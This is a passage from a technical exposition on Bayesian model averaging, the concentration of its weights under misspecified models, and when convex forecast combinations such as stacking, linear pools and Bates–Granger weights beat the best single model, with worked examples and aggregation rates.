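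In one simulation, Yang and Zhu generated DNA for four species from a "star" tree, in which no two species are more closely related than any other two. They compared the three trees that group the species into pairs, using an evolutionary model that wrongly assumed the same rate of change at every site. The three trees were therefore equally wrong. The share of data sets in which one tree received more than 99% of the weight rose from 8% with the shortest sequences to 97% with the longest.

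In another simulation, which was closer to practice, one of the three trees was true but the evolutionary model was still wrong. A false tree received more than 99% of the weight in 4% of data sets with 1,000 sites, 17% with 10,000, 10% with 100,000 and none with a million. As with the normal forecasters, confident mistakes became more common with more data before they disappeared.

As with Minka's circles, a defender of Bayes' rule could blame the analyst's list of models, and adding a model with a probability of 0.5 solves the coin problem. Yang and Zhu consider this reply legitimate but argue that a good method should not be so sensitive to its assumptions, and that biologists may have no reason to believe in a star tree. How much a tie matters also depends on the purpose. A forecaster who ends up with one of two equally good models predicts as well as she would with the other, although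 she misses the gain from mixing them. But a biologist who reads the weights as evidence about evolution can draw an unfounded conclusion.

### What makes the log odds vary

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, derived the variance of the log odds for two linear regressions. They assumed that both models use the same known noise variance $s^2$, while the true noise variance is $s_*^2$. With B for the ratio of the two marginal likelihoods, which is called the Bayes factor and equals the posterior odds under equal prior weights,

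$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln B) = \frac{s_*^2}{s^2}\cdot\frac{\lVert \hat\mu_1 - \hat\mu_2 \rVert^2}{s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s_*^2}{s^2}\right)^2 \lVert H_1 - H_2 \rVert_F^2.$$

The vector $\hat\mu_i$ contains model i's best approximation to the true mean of every observation, so the first term is large if the two models' approximations are very different. The matrix $H_i$ turns the data into model i's fitted values, and the distance between the two matrices measures how much of their flexibility the models do not share. Both terms increase if the models assume too little noise. For N(3,1) and N(4,1), which have no parameters to estimate, the second term is zero and the first is n, which agrees with the standard deviation of √n above.

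The formula depends only on the models' distance from each other, not on their distance from the truth. But models that are all far from the truth can be farther apart. The riskiest list is therefore a short one of very different models, which is common in applied work. This is also another reason for Gelman's preference for continuous model expansion, since every model in a continuous family has close neighbours.

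Oelrich and colleagues checked two published comparisons by resampling the data. One compared nine versions of the theory-based model of the United States economy that Geweke and Amisano also used. On the original data, one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. Some version exceeded 0.99 in only 35% of 1,000 resampled data sets, and the winners included five different versions. The other study used brain scans from 25 people to test which of three brain regions receives sound first when a person listens to speech. The original data gave one region a probability of 1.00 after rounding, but a noticeable minority of the resampled data sets conclusively supported another.

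Resampling shows how easily the weights could have been different, but not which model is best. The regression formula also does not fully explain the economic example, where each alternative fixes one parameter of the basic version. Oelrich and colleagues extended the formula to models of several series at once and found that the variance can be large if the models disagree about particular combinations of the series and also understate the noise in those combinations.

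### When one model contains another

The outcome is different if two models tie because one is a special case of the other. Suppose the truth is N(3,1), and an analyst compares that model with N(μ,1), where μ is unknown and has a normal prior with mean 3 and variance 1. Both models include the truth. At μ = 3 they make identical forecasts, so the chance term of order √n vanishes along with nΔ, and only the terms of order ln n and smaller remain. The odds in favour of the smaller model are exactly

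$$\sqrt{n+1}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{n+1}\cdot\frac{X}{2}\right), \qquad X = n(\bar y - 3)^2.$$

X has the same distribution at every sample size, chi-squared with one degree of freedom, so the odds of the smaller model grow only like √n. Its median weight is 0.89 after 100 observations and 0.99 after 10,000. With d superfluous parameters instead of one, the odds grow like $n^{d/2}$, so BMA still concentrates on the smaller model, but polynomially rather than exponentially in n.

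Akaike weights do not concentrate at all in this situation. The larger model's maximised log likelihood is higher by X/2, and its penalty is higher by exactly 1. The odds in favour of the smaller model are therefore

$$e^{\,1 - X/2} \;\le\; e.$$

The true, smaller model's weight never exceeds e/(1 + e), about 0.73, even with a million observations. In about 16% of samples, X exceeds 2 and the larger model gets more weight. Pseudo-BMA behaves the same way in large samples, because its score then agrees with half the AIC.

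This is an exception to the rule that exponential weights concentrate, but it does little to improve prediction because the two models that share the weight forecast almost the same thing. The larger model estimates μ with an error of about 1/√n, which adds an average of only 1/(2n) nats to its loss on each forecast. If the larger model is better by a fixed amount, Akaike weights concentrate on it exponentially fast, as BMA weights do.

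Models that merely overlap can also keep intermediate weights. In an example from Yang and Zhu, one model restricts a coin's probability of heads to between 0.4 and 0.6, while another allows any value from 0 to 1. Both have uniform priors and the coin is fair. The narrower model's prior density is five times as high at 0.5, so its posterior probability converges to 5/6.

Hong and Preston considered models whose gap Δ shrinks as the sample grows. If a smaller model is slightly wrong, nΔ favours the larger one, while the penalty of (d/2) ln n for d extra parameters favours the smaller one. The two roughly cancel if Δ is about d ln n/(2n), and the weights then need not approach 0 or 1. With one extra parameter and 1,000 observations, that gap is 0.0035 nats per observation. A real gap does not shrink as more data arrive, but the assumption describes samples in which the difference between the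 models is about as small as the data can detect.

They suggest that this may explain why averages so often outperform single models in economic forecasting, since the models may all be wrong and close to one another. They also call the weights in a tie between non-nested models non-degenerate, because neither weight converges to 1. In the coin example, though, there is little averaging, since one model usually has nearly all the weight in any given large data set. Such models keep intermediate weights only if their forecasts also become more alike as the data set grows. In the normal example, the distance between the two centres would have to shrink like 1/√n.

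### Learning rates and discounting

An analyst can also try to prevent concentration by choosing a smaller learning rate. The log odds have mean ηnΔ and standard deviation ησ√n, so the result depends on how η changes with n. For N(3,1) and N(4,1):

| Learning rate | Log odds, mean ± standard deviation | Weight of N(3,1) at the mean log odds, n = 100 | Same, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1n ± √n | 0.99995 | above 0.99999 |
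| 0.1 | 0.01n ± 0.1√n | 0.73 | above 0.99999 |
| 1/√n | 0.1√n ± 1 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| 1/n | 0.1 ± 1/√n | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Any constant learning rate above zero only delays concentration. A rate of order 1/√n, a common choice in prediction with expert advice because it limits regret, slows concentration further but does not stop it. When two models are equally good, this rate keeps the standard deviation of the log odds from growing, so their weights stay moderate instead of moving to 0 and 1 by chance.

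A learning rate of c/n prevents concentration because it replaces the total loss in the exponent with c times the average loss, which converges to a constant. But the resulting weights are not necessarily good for a mixture. With c = 1, they hardly differ from the prior weights. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which give the mixture the correct mean of 3.4, would require a c of about 4, and that value can't be determined from the two models' separate average losses.

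Exponential discounting prevents permanent concentration. The analyst multiplies the loss from t periods ago by $\gamma^t$, with γ between 0 and 1, so old losses fade and the total stops growing. In the long run the log odds have mean ηΔ/(1 − γ) and standard deviation $\eta\sigma/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$. For the two normal models, with γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 3.2, so N(4,1) continues to have the larger weight 27% of the time. With γ = 0.99 the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 7. One model then has more than 99% of the weight about 80% of the time, but which model that is can still change.

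Discounting makes more sense if the best model changes over time. In Geweke and Amisano's record, the model that regresses each series on recent values averaged 0.33 nats per quarter less loss than the factor model from 1985 to 2007. Its BMA weight stayed negligible because the factor model had already built up a large lead. With γ = 0.95, the 0.33-nat advantage would produce expected log odds of 6.6 in favour of the regression model once the earlier quarters had little influence. The weights would shift to the new leader, but they would again be close to 0 and 1.

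### Large model classes

The proofs above are for a short, fixed list of models. If the list is very long, or each model contains many possible parameter values, many poor candidates can together have more weight than the best one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) shows in experiments that this can happen in ordinary regression.

In one experiment they averaged over polynomials of degree 0 to 50, all of which assumed the noise had the same variance everywhere. The true relationship was a flat line at zero. For each observation, they tossed a fair coin. Heads produced a random x between −1 and 1 and a noisy y around zero, while tails produced the point (0,0) exactly. The simplest model contained the best available description, and the prior gave it substantial weight. Yet after 100 observations the averaged prediction was a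 wiggly curve with a large squared error. Standard Bayes performed very well when the noise variance was constant.

In similar experiments with up to 50 predictors, of which four mattered, the posterior favoured models that were too complex and recovered only at very large sample sizes. With up to 100 predictors, recovery took much longer. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many predictors the posterior might never recover, but they stress that their experiments do not prove this. Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved that this kind of permanent failure can occur in a more artificial classification problem.

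This result is consistent with a general theorem that it seems to contradict, which Grünwald and van Ommen trace to Andrew Barron. Under the theorem, the Bayesian average must predict almost as well in log loss as the best single element over time, whether or not the models are true. Here the average predicted better than the best element. Polynomials that were individually poor agreed near x = 0, so their mixture had a small variance there and gave a high density to the points at exactly (0,0). After about 90 observations, the mixture's accumulated log loss was more than 30 nats lower than that of the best element. If the models and prior had been correct, the probability of such a lead would have been less than $e^{-30}$. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*, and it is possible only if some mixture of the elements is closer to the truth than any single element.

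BMA therefore got some of the benefit of a combination because its weights did not concentrate on one model. This is not a problem for a forecaster who cares only about log loss. But the mixture's low log loss came from its variance, and its mean, which determines squared error, was badly wrong.

Their remedy is to lower the learning rate. The generalised posterior is

$$\pi(\theta \mid y, \eta) \;\propto\; \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)^{\eta}.$$

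The exponent applies to the likelihood of each parameter value. This generally differs from raising each model's marginal likelihood to the power η, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in a longer report with the same title.

The two normal forecasters show why a lower rate helps. The guarantee against confident mistakes failed because the ratio of the worse model's density to the better one's had an expected value above 1. With a learning rate of η, the relevant expectation is

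$$\mathrm{E}\left[\left(\frac{p_4(y)}{p_3(y)}\right)^{\eta}\right] = e^{-0.1\eta + \eta^2/2},$$

where $p_3$ and $p_4$ are the densities of N(3,1) and N(4,1). It is at most 1 if η is 0.2 or less. At those rates, N(4,1) again gets more than 0.99 of the weight in at most about 1% of samples, as if N(3,1) were true. The price at η = 0.2 is that the log odds grow only a fifth as fast.

Grünwald and van Ommen apply the same condition to every element of a large class. If the learning rate η is low enough, the generalised posterior is identical to an ordinary posterior for a modified set of distributions that contains the truth. No mixture can be closer to the truth than the truth itself, so hypercompression becomes impossible and the posterior concentrates on the best element. Lowering the learning rate is therefore meant to make concentration reliable, not to find the best mixture.

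The right rate depends on the unknown truth, so a method called SafeBayes estimates it from the data. For each candidate rate, SafeBayes computes the posterior before every observation and records the *average* log loss, on that observation, of parameter values drawn from the posterior. It then chooses the rate with the lowest total. Using the log loss of the averaged forecast instead would favour rates near 1, because hypercompression lowers that loss. In the polynomial experiment, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted well. Across the experiments, it was far better than standard Bayes when the models were wrong and usually only slightly worse when they were right.

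Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose their data to produce the problem. It shrank but did not disappear when they added a little noise to the easy points. Rianne de Heide also found the problem in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution data from London, where SafeBayes substantially outperformed standard Bayes.

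## Proofs about the limit: when a convex combination beats the best model

Every model on a list is a convex combination of the listed models, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on the others. The best convex combination therefore never has a higher expected loss than the best model. Since BMA weights usually end up on the best model, BMA's long-run excess loss relative to the best convex combination is the difference between these two expected losses, which is sometimes zero.

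### A test for log loss

Let k be the best model under log loss and j another model on the list. If an analyst gives model j a weight of w and model k the rest, her expected log loss falls, compared with using model k alone, by

$$G(w) = \mathrm{E}\big[\ln(1 - w + wR)\big], \qquad R = \frac{p_j(y)}{p_k(y)}.$$

At w = 0 this gain is zero and its slope is

$$G'(0) = \mathrm{E}[R] - 1.$$

Mixing in model j helps exactly when the expected ratio E[R] exceeds 1. A small weight on model j then reduces the loss. Otherwise, G starts out flat or decreasing, and it cannot rise later because the logarithm is concave, so the slope of G cannot increase with w.

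The test also works for a whole list. With $R_j$ for the ratio of model j's density to that of model k, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathrm{E}\Big[\ln \sum_j w_j R_j\Big] \;\le\; \ln \sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{E}[R_j].$$

If no expected ratio is above 1, the right-hand side is at most zero, so no combination of any number of models beats model k.

Model k is the best model because the average *logarithm* of the ratio is negative. The average ratio can still be above 1, because a few large ratios raise it much more than they raise the average logarithm. If ln R is normally distributed with mean −Δ, where Δ is the loss gap, and variance σ², the expected ratio is $e^{-\Delta + \sigma^2/2}$, so mixing helps when σ² > 2Δ. A small gap and a large variance also mean that the log odds of two models take longer to reliably favour the better one. Mixing therefore often helps most when exponential weights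 are slowest to settle on the better model.

In the example of the normal forecasters, the truth is N(3.4,1), and ln R for N(4,1) against N(3,1) is y − 3.5. It has mean −0.1 and variance 1, so the expected ratio is $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49. The best mixture puts weight 0.618 on N(3,1) and 0.382 on N(4,1). Its distance from the truth is 0.011 nats, 86% less than the 0.080 nats for N(3,1) alone. The other six forecasters cannot improve this mixture, because their expected ratios to it are all below 1. An analyst whose BMA weights have settled on N(3,1) therefore loses 0.069 nats per observation compared with the best mixture, or 69 nats over 1,000 observations.

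In *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, Machete (2011) interprets the ratio as the return on a bet. Suppose a bookmaker sets odds according to N(3,1) and takes no commission, and a gambler spreads her stake over the possible outcomes according to N(4,1). Each unit she stakes returns R. If she stakes a fraction w of her capital and keeps the rest, her capital is multiplied by 1 − w + wR, and G(w) is the expected increase in the logarithm of her capital. If she staked everything each time, her capital would shrink by about 10% per bet in the long run, because N(4,1) is the worse model, but if she staked 38% each time, it would grow by about 7% per bet.

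For two records of past forecasts, Machete states that some mixture has a lower average log loss than either forecaster alone if and only if the averages of R and 1/R are both above 1.

Even a very poor model can pass the test. When the true distribution is N(3.4,1), the expected ratio of N(b,1) to N(3,1) is $e^{0.4(b-3)}$, which exceeds 1 for every b above 3. N(8,1), the farthest of the eight from the truth, therefore passes, while N(2,1), which is much closer, fails with a ratio of 0.67. This is because the means of N(2,1) and N(3,1) are both below the true mean, while the mean of N(8,1) is above it. The gain from adding a model that passes can be tiny. The best weight for N(8,1) in a combination with N(3,1) is about 0.0002, and it reduces the loss by less than 0.0001 nats.

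### When no combination helps

If model k is the true process, the expected ratio is

$$\mathrm{E}[R] = \int p_k(y)\,\frac{p_j(y)}{p_k(y)}\,dy = 1.$$

The curve G then starts out flat, and any weight on a different model increases the loss. The same identity limits confident mistakes by BMA when the true model is on the list. If the expected ratio is above 1, that limit no longer holds and mixing becomes worthwhile.

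Mixing can therefore help only if the true process is missing from the list, but its absence does not guarantee a gain. Suppose the truth has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. N(3,1) is now 0.32 nats from the truth, four times as far as in the original example. Yet the expected ratio of N(4,1) to N(3,1) is $e^{-0.375}$, or 0.69, and the other six forecasters have ratios of 0.69 or less. These ratios are all below 1, so no mixture beats N(3,1). N(3,1) has the right centre but is already too wide, and mixing it with any other forecaster on the list would make it even wider.

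| True process | Distance of N(3,1) from it, in nats | Expected ratio of N(4,1) to N(3,1) | Does mixing in N(4,1) help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 3.4, standard deviation 1 | 0.08 | 1.49 | Yes |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.69 | No |
| Mean 3, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.22 | 1.87 | Yes |
| Mean 3.4, standard deviation 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.98 | No |

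The last two rows show that whether mixing helps depends heavily on the spread of the forecasts. Mixing helps when the models are too narrow, even if the best one has the right centre, but not when they are much too wide, even if the truth lies between their centres. Machete, who measures sharpness by entropy, proved that mixing a forecast with a less sharp one never makes it sharper. He therefore rescaled the spread of the forecasts at the same time as he chose the weights. In the third row, halving the standard deviation of N(3,1) would recover the truth exactly.

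The test works the same way for forecasts of yes-or-no events. In Yang and Zhu's example of a fair coin, one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The expected ratio is 1.08, and an equal mixture gives heads its true probability of 0.5. If the models instead give 0.4 and 0.42, they err in the same direction and the ratio is 0.993, so the better model predicts best alone.

Minka's circles example easily meets this test. If each hypothesis again gives a probability of 0.8 to the class it predicts and is wrong on 20% of the points, the ratio of the probabilities that two hypotheses give to the true class is 1 on 60% of the points, 4 on 20% and 1/4 on 20%, so its expected value is 1.45.

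### Squared error and the Bates–Granger weights

Economists worked out the corresponding result for point forecasts much earlier. Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, setting the weights from each set's past errors. They found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set.

Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the mean squared errors of two forecasts, with $m_1$ the smaller, and let c be the expected product of their errors $e_1$ and $e_2$. With weight w on the second forecast, the combination has a mean squared error of

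$$(1-w)^2 m_1 + w^2 m_2 + 2w(1-w)\,c.$$

Its slope at w = 0 is 2(c − m₁), so combining helps exactly when c is below the smaller mean squared error. The best weight is

$$w^* = \frac{m_1 - c}{m_1 + m_2 - 2c}.$$

For unbiased forecasts, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the error variances and $c$ is their covariance. Suppose the variances are 1 and 4. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, $c$ is 0.4, the best weight on the second forecast is 0.14, and the combined variance is 0.91. If the correlation is 0.8, $c$ is 1.6, and any positive weight on the second forecast makes the combination worse than the first forecast alone. A combination can beat the first forecast only if the correlation is below 0.5, the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. If two forecasts are equally accurate, a combination has lower variance than either alone whenever the correlation is below 1.

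Bates and Granger considered only pairs, and Newbold and Granger extended the method to longer lists in 1974, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of such work. With Σ for the matrix of expected error products and **1** for a vector of ones, the general solution is

$$w = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}{\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}}.$$

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: the forecasts are unbiased, the weights sum to one, and the errors have finite second moments. The formula can give negative weights. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, it gives the first forecast a weight of 4/3 and the second −1/3, for a variance of 0.8. Convex combinations cannot achieve this reduction in variance because they don't allow negative weights. Forecasters who combine whole distributions usually have to use convex combinations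 anyway, because negative weights can produce negative probabilities.

Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, recommend that weights for point forecasts not be required to be nonnegative or sum to one. In their example, an outcome depends on two unrelated predictors, and each model uses one of them. If both predictors matter equally, weights that sum to one give each model a half, so the combined forecast includes only half of each effect. A weight of 1 on each model would include both effects in full.

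A combination of two models can have the lowest squared error even when one model alone has the lowest log loss. Take 3 and 4 as point forecasts of a value drawn from N(3.4,1). Here $m_1$ is 1.16, $m_2$ is 1.36 and c is 0.76, so the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and they reduce the mean squared error to 1, the variance of the noise. The weights that minimized log loss were slightly different, 0.618 and 0.382, because log loss depends on the mixture's spread as well as its mean. If the true standard deviation is only 0.4, as in the last row of the table, the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 halve the mean squared error from 0.32 to 0.16, but applying them to the two distributions would increase the log loss.

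### Lists of several models

Geweke and Amisano proved several theorems about optimal linear pools of any size, assuming a stable process under which each model's average log score converges. The expected log score is then concave in the weights. If no models are redundant, it is strictly concave, so a single set of weights is best, and the weights that maximise the past log score converge to it. If one of the models is true, the best set gives it all the weight.

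Their results also apply to ties. If two models make different forecasts but have the same expected log score, neither can be the true model. The expected log score is strictly concave in the mixture weight, so any mixture of the two scores higher than either one alone. BMA concentrates on one of the two by chance, so it always misses this gain.

For pools of more than two models, Geweke and Amisano proved that a model which gets no weight in any two-model pool also gets none in the full pool. An analyst can therefore discard some models by checking pairs. The converse is false, because a model can get no weight in the full pool and still get weight in a two-model pool. They show this with an example of three models and two observations. The table gives the density each model assigned to the value that occurred.

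| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Equal mixture of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observation | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Second observation | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Total log loss | 1.83 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.20 |

Model A has the lowest loss of the three and would get a positive weight in a pool with B alone or with C alone. In the pool of all three it gets none, because the equal mixture of B and C predicts both observations better than A does, and any weight on A would make the pool's predictions worse. If the two kinds of observation keep occurring equally often, BMA moves all its weight onto A, while the optimal pool keeps all its weight on B and C. BMA's loss is then 0.32 nats per observation higher than the pool's.

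A second example, with four observations, shows that a model can lose its weight when an analyst removes another model from the list.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Equal mixture of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Second observation | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Third observation | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Fourth observation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

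The optimal pool gives each model a third of the weight. Without C, the average ratio of A's density to B's is 0.995, so B gets all the weight. A was useful because it did well on the observations that C predicted badly. Pool weights therefore describe what each model adds to the others on the list, not how the models rank, and they can change completely when the list changes.

Even the best pool can be far from the true distribution. In another of Geweke and Amisano's examples, each value comes from N(1,1) if the previous value was positive and from N(−1,1) if it was negative. Two models ignore the previous value and fit a single normal distribution, one with a mean of at least 1 and the other with a mean of at most −1. Both fitted variances are 3 because each distribution has to cover both groups of values.

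| Forecast | Expected log loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| Either model alone | 1.97 |
| Best pool of the two fitted models | 1.87 |
| Mixture with all parameters fitted together | 1.76 |
| True process | 1.42 |

The pool closes about a fifth of the gap between the single models and the truth. Fitting the means, variances and weights together closes about two fifths, because each component can then fit one group of values and its variance can fall to 1. Geweke and Amisano proved that such a jointly fitted mixture is never worse in the limit than the pool. Closing the rest of the gap would require using the previous value, which no fixed weights on these two models can do.

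### Whether stacking finds the best weights

Stacking estimates the loss of each combination from leave-one-out predictions, and its weights are best in the limit only if these estimates converge to the expected loss on the next observation. Le and Clarke (2016) prove that, for any fixed weights, the difference between the average leave-one-out loss and this expected loss goes to zero as n grows. Their theorem covers a finite list of models that learn their parameters from independent observations.

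The conditions depend on the loss. For squared error, the outcome must have slightly more than four finite moments under each model, and for absolute error slightly more than two. For log loss, the theorem requires a bound on how extreme the models' log predictive densities can be, and that bound must have finite fourth moments in a suitable sense. For all three losses, the predictors and parameters must stay within bounded sets, and the densities must vary smoothly with the predictors.

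Yao and colleagues rely on this theorem when they call stacking weights asymptotically optimal, but it proves less than that. Le and Clarke compute the expected loss as if the average of the listed models generated the data. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) point out in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* that a guarantee about real forecasts requires convergence under the process that actually generates the data.

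Zulj and colleagues prove such a guarantee for one case, the stacking of posterior means from Bayesian linear regressions with normal priors. The true mean may depend on infinitely many predictors, of which the models use only some. With L(w) for the total squared distance between the combined forecasts and the true means, and $\hat w$ for the stacking weights, they show that

$$\frac{L(\hat w)}{\min_w L(w)} \;\to\; 1 \quad \text{in probability.}$$

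In large samples, stacking then does as well as someone who knew the true means and chose the best weights. The proof requires that no single observation have too much influence on the fit, that the noise have bounded fourth moments, and that the total error of the best combination grow fast enough as n increases. The last condition fails if one of the regressions is correct, because its total error then stays bounded, so the theorem applies only to lists without a true model.

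For logistic regressions, which predict yes-or-no outcomes, Zulj and colleagues have only a partial result. They adapt an existing theorem that requires each model's estimates to converge at a rate of 1/√n, but nobody has proved that Bayesian estimates from wrong models converge this fast when the predictors vary between observations.

Each of these results assumes that some process generates the data, even if nobody can write it down. Le and Clarke reserve the term M-open for problems in which nobody can conceive of a true process. The limit in their theorem has no meaning in that case, and they claim only for M-complete problems that stacking is optimal.

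### The sense in which BMA is optimal

BMA's own guarantee assumes that nature draws the true model and its parameters from the analyst's prior. After the data y, the distribution of the next observation $\tilde y$ is

$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \sum_k p(M_k \mid y)\, p(\tilde y \mid y, M_k),$$

which is the BMA forecast itself. Any other forecast q has an expected log loss that is higher by the KL divergence of q from this distribution. Since this is true for every possible data set, no other method, including stacking, can have a lower loss on average over the prior. The mean of the BMA forecast likewise has the lowest expected squared error, a result that Zulj and colleagues credit to Clyde and Iversen.

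Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether N(3,1) or N(4,1) generates all the data. BMA starts with an equal mixture and shifts toward the true model. Its total log loss never exceeds the true model's by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however long the series. An analyst who kept the equal mixture would incur on average 0.11 nats more log loss per observation than the true model, and the excess would pass 0.69 nats after seven observations.

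The guarantee holds on average over the prior, so BMA can do badly for a particular truth to which the prior gives low probability. For example, Fong and Holmes's sloping line lost to a constant under a very vague prior. Yao and colleagues simulated an M-closed problem in which BMA predicted much worse than stacking in the larger samples, and they attributed this to the parameter priors.

*Model Averaging Is Asymptotically Better Than Model Selection For Prediction* (Le and Clarke, 2022) proves a weaker guarantee that does not need the right prior. In the limit, six kinds of model average, including BMA and stacking, are at least as accurate as any of their component models. For BMA, the proof assumes that the true model is on the list and shows that its weight goes to 1. Le and Clarke describe the weights as "doing model selection more than model approximation". They extend the result to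 lists of wrong models when the weight concentrates on the one with the smallest KL divergence. BMA then has the same squared error as that model, so the extension also needs that model to have the smallest squared error on the list.

When the true model is on the list, stacking with log loss also converges to the true forecast, so BMA has no advantage over it in the limit. With a reasonable prior, BMA's advantage is at finite sample sizes. When the true process is not on the list and some model's expected ratio to the best model is above 1, the best combination keeps its advantage over BMA even in the limit, provided the BMA weights concentrate on that best model.

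## Proofs about finite samples: what it costs to estimate a combination

An analyst has to estimate the weights of the best convex combination, and errors in her estimates can add more to the expected squared error than mixing removes. If the point forecasts are again 3 and 4, but the values come from N(3.05,1), the forecast 3 alone has an expected squared error of 1.0025. The best combination puts a weight of 0.05 on the forecast 4 and lowers the error to 1.

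An analyst who minimises past squared error gives the forecast 4 a weight of $\bar y - 3$, or zero if the sample mean is below 3. After 100 observations the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.1, so in most samples her weight is off by 0.05 or more. Her expected squared error on the next value is 1.0059, which is worse than using the forecast 3 alone. Her combination predicts better than that forecast on average only after about 280 observations. BMA also predicts better than she does at n = 100, because N(3,1) leads N(4,1) by an average of 45 nats and gets practically all the weight. Equal weights involve no estimation, which may partly explain why they often do well in practice.

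### Two targets and their rates

Statisticians study this trade-off under the name of aggregation. In *Optimal rates for aggregation of affine estimators*, Peng (2026) traces the framework to Nemirovski's work in 2000 and Tsybakov's *Optimal Rates of Aggregation* (2003). The analyst has K fixed prediction functions, perhaps from models fitted to a separate sample, and n observations of an unknown function plus noise with variance σ². A forecast's error is its average squared distance from the unknown function, so it excludes the noise in the observations.

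She can try to predict as well as the best single model or as well as the best convex combination. The optimal rate for either target is the smallest excess error that any method can guarantee in the worst case, apart from constant factors. In units of σ², the rates are:

| Target | Length of the list | Optimal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | any | $(\ln K)/n$ |
| Best convex combination | $K \le \sqrt n$ | $K/n$ |
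| Best convex combination | $K > \sqrt n$ | $\sqrt{\ln(1 + K/\sqrt n)/n}$ |

If the weights can be any real numbers, the rate is K/n even when the list of models is long. *Aggregation for Gaussian regression* (2007) ranks the best single model as the easiest target to match, followed by the best convex combination and then the best linear combination.

Singling out one of K candidates takes about ln K nats of information. A convex combination has K − 1 free weights, and estimating each one adds an error of order 1/n, as it does for a regression coefficient. When K is large, the analyst doesn't have to estimate every weight. Suppose she draws m models at random, using the best weights as probabilities, and averages them equally. The squared distance between this average and the best combination is of order 1/m, and finding a good set of m models adds an error of about (m/n) ln(K/m). Ignoring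 logarithms, the total error is smallest when m is near √n, where it is of order 1/√n.

### When mixing repays its cost

With K = 10 and n = 400, √n is 20, so the rate K/n applies. The excess error is (ln 10)/400 = 0.006 for the best single model and 10/400 = 0.025 for the best combination, about four times as much. Let D be the gain from mixing, meaning the error of the best model minus that of the best combination. If we take the unknown constants to be 1, aiming for the combination gives the lower total error when

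$$D > \sigma^2\,\frac{K - \ln K}{n},$$

which is 0.019σ² here. For longer lists, the other convex rate replaces K/n.

| K, with n = 400 | Excess over the best model | Excess over the best combination | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.082 |

These are worst-case orders of magnitude, and a particular problem can be much easier. As a rough illustration, suppose ten forecasts each have an error of 0.1σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The best combination is the equal average, and its gain over a single forecast is 0.09σ²(1 − ρ). This gain exceeds the added estimation error if ρ is below about 0.79 with 400 observations, or below about 0.98 with 4,000. For a fixed list of forecasts, any fixed gain eventually exceeds the added estimation error as the number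 of observations grows.

Under log loss, estimating the weight w in a mixture of two models from n observations adds about 1/(2n) nats to the average loss in large samples, whatever the true process, if the best weight lies strictly between 0 and 1. If R is the ratio of the two models' densities, ln(1 − w + wR) has slope s = (R − 1)/(1 − w + wR) and second derivative −s². The estimated weight has a variance of about 1/(nE[s²]), and the average excess loss is half the curvature E[s²] times this variance, or 1/(2n). For K models that all have positive weight in a unique best combination, it is (K − 1)/(2n). Mixing N(3,1) and N(4,1) gained 0.069 nats when the truth was N(3.4,1), so by this approximation fewer than ten observations are enough for the gain to exceed the loss from estimating the weight, though the approximation is rough for such small samples.

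Mixing can also pay when one regression contains another. Suppose the larger model has k extra coefficients. Let s now stand for the total squared error from leaving them out and v = kσ² for the total error from estimating them. With weight γ on the larger model, this part of the error is

$$(1-\gamma)^2 s + \gamma^2 v,$$

which has a minimum of sv/(s + v) at γ = s/(s + v). If s and v are equal, the best mixture halves the error of either model, a gain of kσ²/(2n) per observation. Estimating γ costs something of order σ²/n, so the gain is unlikely to repay the cost when k is 1 but easily does when k is 40. Peng (2023), in *Model averaging*, shows that a standard way of estimating such weights is closely related to Stein's shrinkage estimators, which pull noisy estimates toward a simpler model.

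The methods that reach the convex rate resemble stacking. Lecué, in *Empirical risk minimization is optimal for the convex aggregation problem*, proved that an analyst reaches it with high probability by minimising the average squared error over all convex combinations of fixed models. If she fits the models to the same data, Mallows' criterion corrects for their optimism. For least-squares regressions with $V_k$ coefficients, the weights minimise

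$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(Y_i - \sum_k w_k \hat f_k(x_i)\Big)^2 + 2\sigma^2 \sum_k w_k V_k.$$

Peng (2026) proves that these weights reach the convex rate without a separate sample. The proof assumes that the analyst knows σ² and that each model's predictions are linear in the outcomes, apart from a constant. Earlier bounds for such models did not settle whether fitting the models and estimating the weights on the same data made the problem harder.

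### What exponential weights achieve

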